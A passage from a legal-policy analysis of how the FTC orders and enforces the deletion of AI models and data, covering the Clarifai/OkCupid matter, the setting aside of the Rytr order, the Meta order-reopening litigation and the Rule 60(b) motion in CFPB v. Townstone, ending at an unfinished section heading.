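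Copies of a deleted model may survive because companies back up their files automatically, engineers save intermediate versions during training, and customers may run a copy on their own machines. An order to destroy "any" affected work product covers the company's own backups, but the company has to find them first. If a forgotten backup turned up a month after the commission cancelled the order, the company would have broken the order while it was in force, but no order would still require it to destroy the copy. Commissioners who had just cancelled the order would be unlikely to sue over the earlier breach.

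Deletion is irreversible only if every copy was deleted, and a company that kept one, by accident or on purpose, gains the most if the order is later cancelled.

### Who can check that a model is gone

The FTC relies mostly on the company's own statements to confirm deletion. Everalbum had to swear that it had finished the deletion and, a year after the order, describe every change it had made to comply. Lying in a sworn statement is a crime even if the agency later cancels the order, but the government would have to prosecute.

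The public sees much less, since the order does not require the FTC to publish any of these statements. The settlement documents and announcements came before the deletion deadlines, so they can't show whether Everalbum did what it promised.

The other early cases are no clearer. In the WW case, a legal commentary on JD Supra found no indication of which algorithms the deletion clause covered, or whether there were any. WW may have destroyed a useful model, or it may have had nothing to destroy. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt, and there is little reason to think anyone there carried out the deletion order against it.

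The Rite Aid settlement had stronger checks on other subjects. According to the FTC, the company had to get independent assessments of its information security program, and its chief executive had to certify compliance every year. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, praised the outside assessments as an essential part of the order. A security assessor might come across a leftover model but is not hired to look for one.

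If a company still sells a facial recognition model, an auditor can look for signs that the model was trained on photos the company was supposed to delete. The auditor compares the model's performance on those photos with its performance on similar photos it was not trained on. Models often do better on their own training data, so a consistent gap would suggest that the company used the forbidden photos. The test requires access to the model and a retained sample of the photos, and keeping a sample may conflict with deleting them. A small gap would not rule out training on the photos, because the model may not have memorized much.

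An auditor can also check where a replacement model came from, but only if the developer recorded digital fingerprints of its data and of the model at intervals from the beginning of training. The auditor repeats parts of the training and sees whether the results match.

Neither method can find a model on a disk that nobody has told the auditor about. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so examining a model cannot show how many copies exist. Finding them takes ordinary investigative work with storage logs, backup schedules, customer contracts and interviews. The FTC could make the search easier by requiring an inventory of models, copies and recipients before the deletion and having an outsider check it afterwards. That would cost the company a little more, but the inventory and the outsider's findings would still exist if a later commission lost interest.

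### OkCupid and Clarifai

In 2026 Clarifai deleted models after an FTC case, although the agency had not ordered it to. The company sells facial recognition and other image analysis, and has had contracts with the U.S. military. In September 2014 its founder, Matthew Zeiler, told Maxwell Krohn, a co-founder of the dating app OkCupid, in an email that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

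OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with demographic and location data. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that Clarifai paid nothing and provided no services in return, and that OkCupid did not restrict how it could use the data. The two companies had no business relationship, but OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, and its president and chief technology officer helped arrange the transfer. OkCupid had promised in its privacy policy not to share users' personal information with anyone outside a few listed categories without giving them a chance to opt out. Clarifai did not fit any of those categories, and OkCupid never told users about the transfer.

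The FTC began investigating after a *New York Times* article in 2019. According to the complaint, OkCupid told the newspaper that it had not assisted Clarifai, and told users that any suggestion it had released their information was false. The agency had to go to court to make OkCupid comply with a demand for information, and it accused OkCupid and its owner, Match, of trying to obstruct the investigation.

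On March 30, 2026, after a 2–0 vote, the FTC filed its complaint and a settlement in a federal court in Texas. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars the defendants from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share, delete or protect OkCupid users' information, or what the app's privacy controls do. The ban applies only to OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, although Match runs about 45 dating platforms. The order describes the ban as permanent, but a later clause ends the whole order after 20 years.

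The defendants must also file a compliance report after one year, and for ten years they must create records and notify the agency of certain corporate changes. They don't have to pay anything, admit anything or tell the affected users, and nobody has to delete anything. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that many earlier FTC privacy settlements required a continuing compliance program and that this one does not. The settlement needs a judge's signature to take effect, and the FTC's case page lists the case as pending.

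Clarifai was not a defendant, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. On April 7, eight days after the announcement, Clarifai certified to the agency that it had deleted the data, according to a document that Reuters saw. On April 16 it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that it had deleted any models trained on the data and had never shared the data with third parties. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them.

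It is unclear what caused the deletion. The order did not cause it, because the order requires no deletion and does not name Clarifai as a party. Clarifai sent its certification to the FTC, so staff may have asked for one, or Clarifai may have wanted to avoid being named in the next complaint. The statement about models went to Trahan's office, and the public may have heard about them only because she asked. Reuters reported when Clarifai certified the deletion but not when it deleted the photos, so Clarifai may have deleted them before the settlement. The most likely explanation is some mix of the FTC's investigation and political attention, but the agency's private contacts with Clarifai are unknown.

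Clarifai may also have lost very little through the deletion. Facial recognition improved enormously after 2014, so a model from that period would probably be worth almost nothing by 2026. Clarifai could have used the photos for more than a decade and kept whatever it learned or earned from them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) raises the possibility that the models survive through licensing or in derivative models. Clarifai's assurance about third parties concerned the data, so it would not rule this out.

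No order required Clarifai's deletion, so nobody can reverse it by cancelling one. It is still not a strong remedy, because the FTC has no order to enforce. If Clarifai missed a copy, the agency would have to start a new case, in which it could try to show that Clarifai had lied to it. Clarifai is also free to train on similar data in the future, subject to general law.

Trahan called the confirmation "a step in the right direction" and said the FTC should never have settled for less. FTC spokesperson Joe Simonson called the issue baseless and accused Democrats of manufacturing it. The settlement's defenders have a reasonable argument, since the FTC could not seek penalties for these violations and OkCupid, the company that broke its promise, did not have the models.

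The agency could still have required OkCupid to instruct Clarifai to delete the photos and anything built from them, as it had required Rite Aid to instruct the recipients of its images. Clarifai might have refused, but its refusal would have been on record. OkCupid would also have sent the instruction within weeks, so a later commission could not have taken it back.

### Model deletion since January 2025

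On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Mark Meador, a Republican FTC commissioner, told a privacy conference in Washington that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options were on the table and that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took his remarks as a sign that the agency might abandon deletion. Meador did not say it would, and his second remark could support deletion where the model itself is the problem.

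The agency's actions since Andrew Ferguson became chair in January 2025 are better evidence than the remark. OkCupid was the first privacy case that Ferguson's FTC brought under Section 5, and it resembled Everalbum's. In both, a company had promised to protect its users' photos, and the photos were used to train facial recognition. The agency did not require OkCupid to delete a model, and according to Hughes and Whitford, it also left deletion out of its $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney. WW's settlement, under the same children's privacy law, had required model deletion. None of the prominent FTC settlements since Ferguson took over appears to require a company to delete a model, though a less publicized order might.

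The choice of cases explains part of this. A law firm's review of 2025 on Mondaq describes declining interest in the use of personal information to train models, and a focus on exaggerated claims about AI products and on protecting minors. Model deletion seldom suits a case about exaggerated claims, because destroying the software would not help customers who want their money back for a service that did not do what the seller claimed. In August 2026, for example, the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over claims about an AI-powered "Active Listening" marketing service, and the three firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000.

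The OkCupid settlement is harder to explain that way, since the whole case was about misused photos. It suggests that the present commission is willing to punish a broken privacy promise without trying to take away what someone else built with the data. Future commissioners could order deletion again in new cases without a new statute or rule, because the agency's legal power to do so is no weaker than it was in 2024. But they could not easily reopen cases settled in the meantime, and by then many of the models from this period will be too old for deletion to matter.

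## How the FTC reopens its own orders

The FTC can change one of its own orders years after the order became final. Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the commissioners "alter, modify, or set aside" an order if changed conditions of fact or law, or the public interest, require it. They can cancel an order, narrow it or make it harsher.

Changed conditions are fairly easy to recognize. A company may have left the business that the order regulates, or a court may have ruled that the banned conduct is legal. The statute does not define the public interest, so the commissioners judge it themselves. In a 1987 decision about the supermarket chain Albertson's, the commission said it weighs the need to change an order against the need to keep it.

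### Who gets a say

To change an order, the commission must follow its Rule 3.72(b) and serve the company with an order to show cause, which states the proposed changes and the reasons for them. The company has 30 days to answer. If it doesn't object, or objects without disputing any facts, the commissioners can decide without a hearing. If there is a substantial dispute about the facts, they must hold whatever hearing they think appropriate, and they can have an administrative law judge take the evidence and recommend a decision.

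A company that wants its order changed files a petition under Rule 2.51, with sworn statements of specific facts. The commission must reopen the order if the company makes a satisfactory case that the facts or the law have changed. If the company relies on the public interest instead, the commission can choose whether to reopen it. The FTC normally puts the petition on the public record for 30 days of comment, and it must decide within 120 days.

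Outsiders can comment when a company asks for relief from an order, but Rule 3.72(b) gives them no such right when the commission acts on its own initiative. A change in political priorities is most likely to undo an order through this second route.

### The case against Rytr

Rytr sells subscribers a service that writes text with generative AI. Its "Testimonial & Review" feature, which drafted consumer reviews, drew the FTC's scrutiny, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). The agency published its complaint and a proposed settlement in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a sweep against five companies. Rytr's was the only one of the five cases in which the commissioners split 3–2 on party lines, according to *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz.

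The FTC accused Rytr of breaking Section 5 in two ways. The first claim used the "means and instrumentalities" theory, under which a company is liable for giving others the means to mislead the public. The second was that offering the review feature was an unfair practice, because the feature could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy.

The FTC's main factual allegation was that Rytr's own records showed some subscribers generating hundreds or thousands of reviews. It also alleged that the feature produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews with little user effort and had almost no legitimate use. It did not allege that anyone had posted one of these reviews.

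Rytr settled, and the order banned it from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for generating consumer reviews or testimonials. Rytr could keep selling its general writing tool and did not have to delete a model.

The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, each wrote a dissent that the other joined. Holyoak stressed that the complaint did not allege that any review had been posted. Ferguson argued that the FTC's theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and billboards, since someone could use any of them for false advertising. He warned that the case "risks strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". The majority made the order final on December 16, 2024.

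### The decision to set the order aside

A year later Ferguson chaired the FTC, and Mark Meador was the only other commissioner. The agency has five seats but counts its quorum from the members in office, so the two could act alone. On December 22, 2025, they voted 2–0 to set aside the entire Rytr order.

In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC gave three reasons for setting aside its earlier order, each of which depends on the one before. It concluded that the complaint had not pleaded a violation of Section 5, that an order correcting no violation could not benefit consumers, and that an order with no benefit unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to the president's executive order on AI and the AI Action Plan.

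Most of the document is about whether the complaint pleaded a violation. The commissioners listed three situations in which courts and the FTC had accepted the means and instrumentalities theory:

- A supplier writes deceptive marketing material, and sellers use it on their customers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5.

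They found that Rytr fit none of these. It had not written marketing material itself. Its feature had an honest use, because a real customer could edit the draft into a real review. Although the company's records showed heavy use, the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that subscribers were using the drafts to deceive anyone.

The new commissioners concluded that the unfairness claim failed because the complaint had no facts showing that consumers had suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial injury. They also found no evidence for the claim that the feature had almost no legitimate use. The complaint described a tool that wrote detailed reviews quickly and with little effort. The 2024 majority had treated that speed as the danger, but the new commissioners considered it a benefit.

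The decision did not end AI enforcement. The commissioners cited with approval the FTC's January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had made unsupported claims about its AI legal service. In the FTC's announcement, Christopher Mufarrige, its head of consumer protection, said the agency was targeting "fraud and tangible consumer harm".

### What Rytr's consent removed

Rytr told the FTC that it agreed to the cancellation and waived its rights under Rule 3.72(b), so the commission didn't have to serve an order to show cause, wait 30 days or consider holding a hearing. Those steps exist to protect a company from changes it opposes, so Rytr lost nothing by waiving them.

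The waiver mattered more to everyone else, because an order to show cause would have told people outside the agency what the commissioners planned to do and why, at least a month before they did it. Consumer groups or state attorneys general could have written in, even without a right to a reply. The proceeding also had no opponent, since both the agency that had brought the case and the company wanted the order gone. The Democratic commissioners who had voted for the order were no longer there to dissent.

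Mintz calls it uncommon for the FTC to set aside a consent order without a petition from the company. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* says the agency appears to have done so only once or twice before in two decades.

### How well the reasons hold up

The legal criticism of the complaint against Rytr is strong. If a company is liable whenever a customer might misuse its writing tool, it is hard to see where liability stops, and the FTC did not allege that any fake review had reached a reader. The best reply is that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews. Nobody buys and reviews thousands of products in good faith, so Rytr arguably had reason to know that something was wrong. The FTC could have based its complaint on that inference but did not.

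But the commissioners claimed more than they had shown. They found that the complaint failed to plead a violation, then wrote that "there was no violation", which is a stronger finding. They had reviewed the complaint roughly as a judge does when a defendant asks for a case to be dismissed, and a judge who finds a complaint too thin will often let the plaintiff add facts and try again. The FTC had investigated Rytr, and its staff could have checked whether subscribers had posted the reviews, but the commissioners cited only the complaint, the dissents and past cases.

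If the FTC can set aside a consent order because its complaint alleged too few facts, many orders are at risk, including some against companies that did break the law. Staff write these complaints after the company has agreed to settle, so they have little reason to include every fact they know.

The claim about AI innovation is the weakest of the three. The commissioners offered no evidence that the ban had hurt Rytr or that another developer had held back a product because of it. The order bound only one company and left most of its business alone. The best defense of the claim is that other companies treat FTC settlements as guidance. Advertising Law Updates' *No More Rytr's Block* (2025), a blog post by a lawyer in the field, says the original case put businesses on notice about misuse of their tools. A cautious developer might well have dropped a similar feature. Still, the commission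 could have reassured that developer by rejecting the legal theory in a policy statement.

The innovation argument also adds little to the commissioners' reasoning. A restriction with no benefit is an undue burden in any industry, so they could have reached the same result without mentioning AI policy.

### The case for cancelling an order based on a mistaken theory

The FTC may forbid only unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition. If the conduct an order prohibits was lawful, the agency is restricting a business without authority, even if the company agreed to the order. Companies often settle because fighting costs more than complying. Rytr faced 19 more years under its order, with civil penalties for any violation.

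Cancelling the order quickly also did limited harm, because it did not take money from consumers or release Rytr from a debt to them. Ferguson and Holyoak had published their objections before the election, 15 months before the cancellation. Ferguson's commission explained its decision in writing, which it would not have done if it had kept the order and quietly ignored it.

The law also gives the commission considerable discretion to reopen orders. In *Elmo Co. v. FTC* (1967), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a decision to reopen an order does not have to meet a higher standard of public interest than the decision to issue it. Three votes were enough to impose an order on Rytr based on a novel theory, so it seems odd to require something more to withdraw that order.

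### The case against treating a new majority's view as the public interest

In the year between the two decisions, the commission's membership changed and the president issued new instructions, but no one claimed that the facts or the law had changed. If disagreeing with an old complaint is enough to satisfy the public interest ground, the commission never needs to meet the changed-conditions half of the test when it acts on its own.

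When an order passes by a 3–2 vote, the next majority can turn the dissent into an order setting the original aside, which is roughly what Ferguson's commission did. If this became routine, companies would learn to settle late in an administration, on terms they expect the next one to cancel. An agency that wanted a lasting order would have to win votes from the other party, which might be healthy, or sue in court, which is slower.

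The commissioners also treated the president's policy as part of the public interest. They wrote that the Rytr order contravened Executive Order 14179, which did not obviously apply to FTC Act cases. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, agencies may in practice come to treat whatever the White House wants as the public interest.

The result in the Rytr case was defensible, but the test the commissioners used is much too easy to meet. A better practice would be to invite public comment whenever the commission acts on its own, review the investigative file as well as the complaint, and explain why a narrower order wouldn't work. For Rytr, the commissioners could have considered replacing the ban with a duty to act on signs of mass-produced reviews. They didn't discuss this option because they saw nothing that needed a remedy.

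### Whether anyone could have gone to court

Section 5(b) gives the company subject to a reopened order 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review the result. Rytr had no reason to ask because it had got what it wanted. The FTC Act gives no similar right to customers, competitors or states.

An outsider could try suing in a district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. The plaintiff would have to show a concrete injury from the commission's decision. A hotel losing guests to a rival with fake reviews might qualify, but it would need evidence that the rival had used Rytr and would have stopped if the ban had remained. That would be hard to prove because Rytr is a small company and its subscribers are anonymous.

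The government would also rely on *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The plaintiff could answer that cancelling a final order is an action, and that Section 5(b) provides a legal test for it. *FTC v. Klesner* (1929) would also help the plaintiff, although Ferguson and Meador quoted it for the point that the commission has broad discretion over the public interest. The Court went on to hold in that case that the FTC should not have sued over a quarrel between two sellers of window shades, because the public had too little at stake. Courts can therefore sometimes check the commission's view of the public interest, at least when it decides to bring a case.

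No one seems to have challenged the Rytr decision in a court of appeals. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) lists only one petition for review of a commission order as of June 30, 2026, filed by the tax software company Intuit to challenge an order against it. A company facing harsher terms has the right to appeal and a reason to do so, but when the commission eases a company's terms, the people harmed by that decision usually cannot challenge it in court.

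### The oil merger orders

Ferguson's commission had used the same reasoning five months before it reopened the Rytr order, in two oil merger cases unrelated to AI. The FTC under Lina Khan had let Exxon buy Pioneer on condition that Pioneer's founder, Scott Sheffield, stay off Exxon's board, and had let Chevron buy Hess on condition that Hess's chief executive, John Hess, stay off Chevron's. The FTC had accused both men of communicating with OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, in ways that could encourage producers to limit output. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented.

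On July 17, 2025, the commission voted 3–0 to set aside each order. It concluded that the complaints had not pleaded an antitrust violation and that the orders did not serve the public interest. Hess joined Chevron's board that summer.

The Chevron reversal was more open than Rytr's, because the companies petitioned and the FTC asked for public comment. In both cases, Republican commissioners dissented from a settlement, gained a majority and cancelled the settlement for the reasons they had given in dissent. The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, six days after the merger decisions, so the commission didn't need the plan to act this way. Rytr's order would have been vulnerable under Ferguson even if the plan had never mentioned the FTC.

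These cases were part of a wider run of reopened orders. The post on Advertising Law Updates reports that the FTC had reopened more orders in 2025 than in any earlier year. That is one lawyer's count, and it presumably includes routine changes that companies requested.

### Whether the AI Action Plan review has reached other orders

Mintz described the Rytr decision as the FTC's first action under the plan's instruction to review existing orders. It also appears to be the only one involving AI. DiResta surveyed the agency's AI enforcement in August 2026, more than a year after the White House published the plan, and reported no other order that the agency had set aside. The FTC also has not announced cancelling or weakening any order with a model deletion clause. A modification could have escaped notice, but law firms follow this subject closely and have good reason to tell clients about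 a second reversal.

After the Rytr decision, Advertising Law Updates predicted more reversals and warned that "little should be considered safe". So far that forecast has been too pessimistic, at least for AI orders.

There may be few good candidates for reopening. Rytr's order was unusual because it banned a type of AI product over what customers might do with it, and the two Republicans had already objected in writing. The other four cases in Operation AI Comply rested mostly on false claims by the sellers themselves. Ferguson had supported the one against DoNotPay, and his commission has kept bringing cases of that kind. The orders with deletion clauses concern misused personal data, which makes most of them harder to criticize.

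The remaining orders could still be changed, even though there have been no further reversals. The commission has no deadline for finishing its review, and at any time before an order expires it can find that the public interest requires a change. An AI company that dislikes its order can also petition for a change, and would now cite Rytr.

### Adding duties to an old order: Rite Aid

Democratic commissioners used Section 5(b) to make orders stricter. The FTC settled a data security case with Rite Aid in 2010. When it sued the company over facial recognition in December 2023, it also alleged that Rite Aid had broken the 2010 order by failing to maintain a proper information security program. In the court settlement, Rite Aid agreed to let the FTC reopen the old order, gave up its rights under Rule 3.72(b) and accepted a replacement order.

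On March 5, 2024, eight days after the judge signed the settlement, Khan's commission reopened the 2010 Rite Aid case and issued the new order. In its *Decision*, the commission did little more than refer to the settlement to explain why this served the public interest. Ferguson's commission gave much fuller reasons for cancelling Rytr's order, although the brief explanation in Rite Aid's case is easier to excuse because the company consented.

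The replacement turned a data security order into an order about AI. The FTC's *Decision and Order* contains the five-year ban on facial recognition and the duty to delete images and the models derived from them. It also covers other automated systems that use customers' biometric information, such as their voices or the way they walk. Before using one, Rite Aid had to assess in writing how it might harm people, including whether characteristics such as skin tone made it less accurate, and repeat the assessment at least once a year.

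The ban and the deletion duty are therefore in an order on the FTC's own docket, which the commissioners could vote to set aside. Doing so would free the company only if the judge's order did not also bind it to those duties. Rite Aid's liquidation means the question no longer has a practical effect in its case, but Meta has been litigating a very similar one since 2023.

### Adding duties over a company's objection: Meta

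Facebook (now Meta) agreed to an FTC privacy order in 2012. In 2019 the government accused the company of violating that order, and the two sides settled. A federal judge, Timothy Kelly, signed an order that required Facebook to pay $5 billion and consent to a new FTC order, which the parties attached. The FTC then reopened the 2012 case and issued the attached order in April 2020, over the dissents of two commissioners who thought the settlement too weak.

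In May 2023 the FTC served Meta with an order to show cause. An independent assessor had found gaps in the company's privacy program, and the agency alleged that Meta had misled parents about who could contact their children on its Messenger Kids app. It proposed to stop Meta from using minors' data to target advertising or improve its algorithms, and from releasing new products until an assessor confirmed that the privacy program had no material gaps. Yuan and Swift (2026) report in *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening* that the proceeding could also end in a ban on using minors' data to train AI.

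All three sitting commissioners, all Democrats, voted for the proposal. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* reported that one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, doubted that the limits on minors' data were closely enough related to Meta's earlier violations. He was questioning how much an agency can add to an old order before it is really bringing a new case. If the commission can attach any new rule it likes to a company already under an order, it can avoid proving a new violation at trial.

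Meta argued that the FTC could not change a consent order without the company's agreement. The commission rejected this in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, which it issued on January 10, 2025, ten days before Trump took office. Meta's main points, and the answers to them, were:

- **Section 5(b) covers only orders that follow a hearing.** The commission replied that it covers any order issued under Section 5. A consent order is one of these, because the company waives the hearing. If consent orders fell outside Section 5, the FTC would have no authority to issue them at all.
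- **The settlement was a contract, and one side can't rewrite a contract.** The commission pointed out that Facebook's 2011 agreement expressly allowed later changes on the same terms as for other orders. Even without that clause, it said, the agency is protecting the public and is more than a party to a bargain.
- **The FTC was trying to punish a violation, which only a court can do.** The commission replied that it was seeking only to change Meta's future duties and could not impose penalties in this proceeding.

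The commission added that Meta would have a hearing on any real dispute of fact and could appeal the outcome, but it did not decide whether the facts justified the changes. Ferguson and Holyoak were on the commission at the time. The ruling treats tightening an order and canceling it as uses of the same power, so Ferguson's commission could not easily reject the ruling.

### Where Meta's case stands

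Meta had also asked Judge Kelly to block the FTC's proceeding, arguing that his court had approved the 2020 settlement and only his court could revise it. Kelly refused in November 2023, reasoning that he had ordered Facebook to consent to the attached FTC order but had not ordered it to obey that order's terms.

The appeals court reversed Kelly on May 16, 2025. In *United States v. Facebook, Inc.*, Randolph (2025) wrote for a unanimous panel that the settlement papers were unclear, so the panel looked at the opinion Kelly had written when he approved them. In it, Kelly had described the whole settlement as the court's order and threatened harsher penalties if Facebook broke the terms in the attachment. The panel concluded that the attachment was part of the court's order and that Kelly kept jurisdiction over it.

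The panel sent the case back so that Kelly could consider Meta's arguments for the first time, including the argument that the FTC may not modify the order. The opinion therefore didn't settle that question, although *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the Yale law journal blog Notice & Comment, said the ruling left the order open to judicial enforcement "but not administrative modification".

Kelly paused the case from August to December 2025, and Meta renewed its motion in February 2026. According to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*, Meta argued that the FTC may not modify a federal court's final judgment. The Justice Department opposed the motion in April. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) quotes the department's argument that Meta settled knowing that the law let the commission modify "its own administrative order". The Trump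 administration is therefore defending a proceeding that Khan's FTC began. It may want the restrictions on Meta or want to preserve the power for other cases, and its brief is consistent with either.

Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that a lawyer for Meta also told a federal judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the company's settlement with the agency. Meta's separate suit claiming that the FTC's in-house proceedings are unconstitutional was on hold at the end of June. None of the 2023 proposals has taken effect. Meanwhile, Meta reached a $17 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026. Under it, Meta will limit minors to two hours a day on its apps and offer them a feed that isn't personalized by an algorithm, according to Smalley (2026), *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections,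 pay $17 billion*.

Meta's argument would also restrict a commission that wanted to help the company. If the attached order belongs to the court and only the court can change it, commissioners could not release Meta from its privacy duties by a 2–0 vote, as they released Rytr. A future FTC that wanted its AI orders to last could deliberately use the same structure, attaching each administrative order to a judgment and having the judge expressly adopt its terms. The next commission would then need a judge's approval to cancel them.

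## How a court judgment is reopened

The FTC cancelled the Rytr order with the votes of two commissioners. If a judge had signed that order, the FTC would have had to file a motion and convince the judge, even though Rytr agreed. Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lists the grounds for such a motion.

Since January 2025, three federal agencies and the companies they had sued have together asked judges to undo the judgments. In each case, the agency's new leaders no longer supported what it had done, and the judge refused the request. None of the cases involved AI, but the same rule governs the court orders against Ring, Edmodo and WW.

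### The grounds for reopening

| Ground | What the party must show | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | Mistake, surprise or excusable neglect | One year |
| (2) | New evidence that it could not have found in time with reasonable diligence | One year |
| (3) | Fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct by the opposing party | One year |
| (4) | The judgment is void | A reasonable time |
| (5) | The judgment is satisfied, rests on an earlier judgment that a court has reversed, or is no longer equitable to apply in future | A reasonable time |
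| (6) | Any other reason that justifies relief | A reasonable time |

After an election, new officials who find what they consider misconduct in an old case file can use grounds (2) and (3) only if the judgment is less than a year old. For most of the judgments they inherit, they have to rely on ground (5) or (6).

Only a party to the case, or its legal representative, can file the motion. The judge has wide discretion, and an appeals court will reverse only if the judge abused it. If an agency and a company file together and the judge agrees, normally nobody can appeal. The outcome of a joint motion therefore depends on one judge to an unusual degree.

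### When a judgment is no longer fair to apply

Ground (5) concerns the future effect of a judgment, so it suits bans and continuing duties. It is of little use for recovering a penalty the company has already paid.

The Supreme Court set the main test in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). In 1979 a Massachusetts county had agreed to build a jail with a separate cell for each inmate awaiting trial. The number of inmates grew faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two men in some cells. The lower courts refused, because an older test allowed changes only to prevent a "grievous wrong". The justices thought that was too rigid for decrees that last for years and sent the case back with a two-step test:

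1. The party that wants the change must show a significant change in the facts or the law.
2. The change to the decree must be suitably tailored to the change in circumstances.

A change in the facts can justify reopening a decree if it makes compliance much more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing the decree unchanged would harm the public interest. A party ordinarily cannot rely on events that it anticipated when it signed the decree. A change in the law can also justify reopening a decree if it makes one of the decree's duties illegal, or legalizes what the decree was meant to prevent.

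The mention of the public interest resembles the FTC's public interest ground for reopening its own orders. Under *Rufo*, however, something must have changed first, and a judge decides whether it has.

*Horne v. Flores* (2009) went further in favor of officials seeking to end a decree. Families in Nogales, Arizona, had sued over the schooling of children learning English, and a court had ordered the state to fund it properly. State officials later asked for relief because Arizona had changed its schools and its laws. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the lower courts had focused too narrowly on funding and should have asked whether Arizona was still breaking federal law. If the state had put a "durable remedy" in place, the lower court had no reason to keep enforcing the order.

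Justice Alito also warned that officials sometimes agree to a decree because they like the policy in it, and so limit what officials elected after them can do. A new administration could quote that passage, but Alito was worried about decrees that bind governments and about federal judges running state institutions. A decree against a company binds the company. The agency's new leaders remain free to bring different cases and follow different policies, but they can't cancel the result of the old case on their own.

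### What counts as extraordinary

The U.S. Supreme Court has read ground (6) narrowly since the 1950s, although the wording sounds generous. Its latest and strictest statement is *BLOM Bank SAL v. Honickman* (2025). Victims of Hamas attacks had sued a bank for allegedly helping the group, and had turned down several chances to add facts to their complaint. After losing on appeal, they asked the trial judge to reopen the case so they could add some. The judge refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

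Justice Thomas set out two requirements for ground (6). It is available only if grounds (1) to (5) do not cover the party's reason, since otherwise people could use it to get around the one-year deadlines. The party must also show "extraordinary circumstances", whatever it plans to do once the case is reopened.

He illustrated the standard with two old cases about men who had lost their American citizenship. One was ill and in jail on criminal charges, without a lawyer or the money to hire one, when the government won by default. The Court reopened his case. The other had lost at trial and decided not to appeal, partly because of the expense. The Court refused to reopen his case because courts do not relieve people from "free, calculated, deliberate choices".

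A company that settles to avoid legal costs looks much more like the second man. The opinion came out on June 5, 2025, while two agencies were trying to use ground (6) to undo judgments they had won.

### CFPB v. Townstone

Townstone Financial was a small Chicago mortgage broker that advertised on its own radio show and podcast. In July 2020 the CFPB, whose director was a Trump appointee, sued the company and its owner, Barry Sturner, alleging that remarks on the show would discourage Black people from applying for mortgages, in violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In one example, the hosts called the city's mostly Black South Side a "war zone", according to Yeatman (2025) in *Judge won’t allow CFPB to vacate settlement in ‘unjust’ Townstone case*, published by the legal group that represented Townstone.

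Judge Franklin Valderrama dismissed the case in 2023 because he read the Act as protecting only people who had applied for credit. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the appeals court disagreed and revived the case in July 2024. Neither court ruled on Townstone's defense that the First Amendment protected what it said on air.

The two sides then settled. Valderrama entered the agreed judgment on November 7, 2024, two days after Trump won the presidential election. Townstone had to pay a $105,000 penalty, obey the Act and follow a compliance program for five years. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Three days later it told the CFPB that it was closing, and it shut down by the end of the year.

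On March 26, 2025, the CFPB's new leaders and Townstone Financial asked Judge Valderrama to vacate the judgment so that the agency could return the money. Their *Joint Rule 60(b)(6) Motion for Relief* (2025) relied on a declaration by Dan Bishop, a senior adviser at the agency who had reviewed its internal files.

Bishop found that staff had used software to search 78.5 hours of Townstone's programs and picked out six remarks from segments totaling 16 minutes. Staff noted in a memo that the show was often "highly critical of the Bureau". No consumer had complained. Bishop concluded that the agency had targeted Townstone for its owner's political views.

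#### The argument for a relaxed test

Townstone and the CFPB argued that the extraordinary circumstances test should be looser when both sides want the judgment set aside. They cited several trial court decisions from the same region that had granted joint or unopposed motions. Judges are usually strict because a losing party may be trying to reargue points it lost, which is not a concern when its opponent agrees. They also argued that *Rufo* makes consent decrees easier to change than other judgments.

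When outside groups objected, CFPB and Townstone Financial argued in *Parties’ Joint Brief Responding to Coalition Amicus Brief Opposing Motion to Vacate* (2025) that vacating the judgment would not harm the public. They said that the appeals court's precedent would survive, that the settlement had decided no facts and had taken little of the judge's time, and that no consumers had received money that they would have to return. They also distinguished Townstone's decree from the one in *Rufo*, which affected many people who were not asking for the change.

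These are good arguments, and the last is the strongest. Townstone had closed, so it had no duties left for the judge to enforce.

#### The opposition and the ruling

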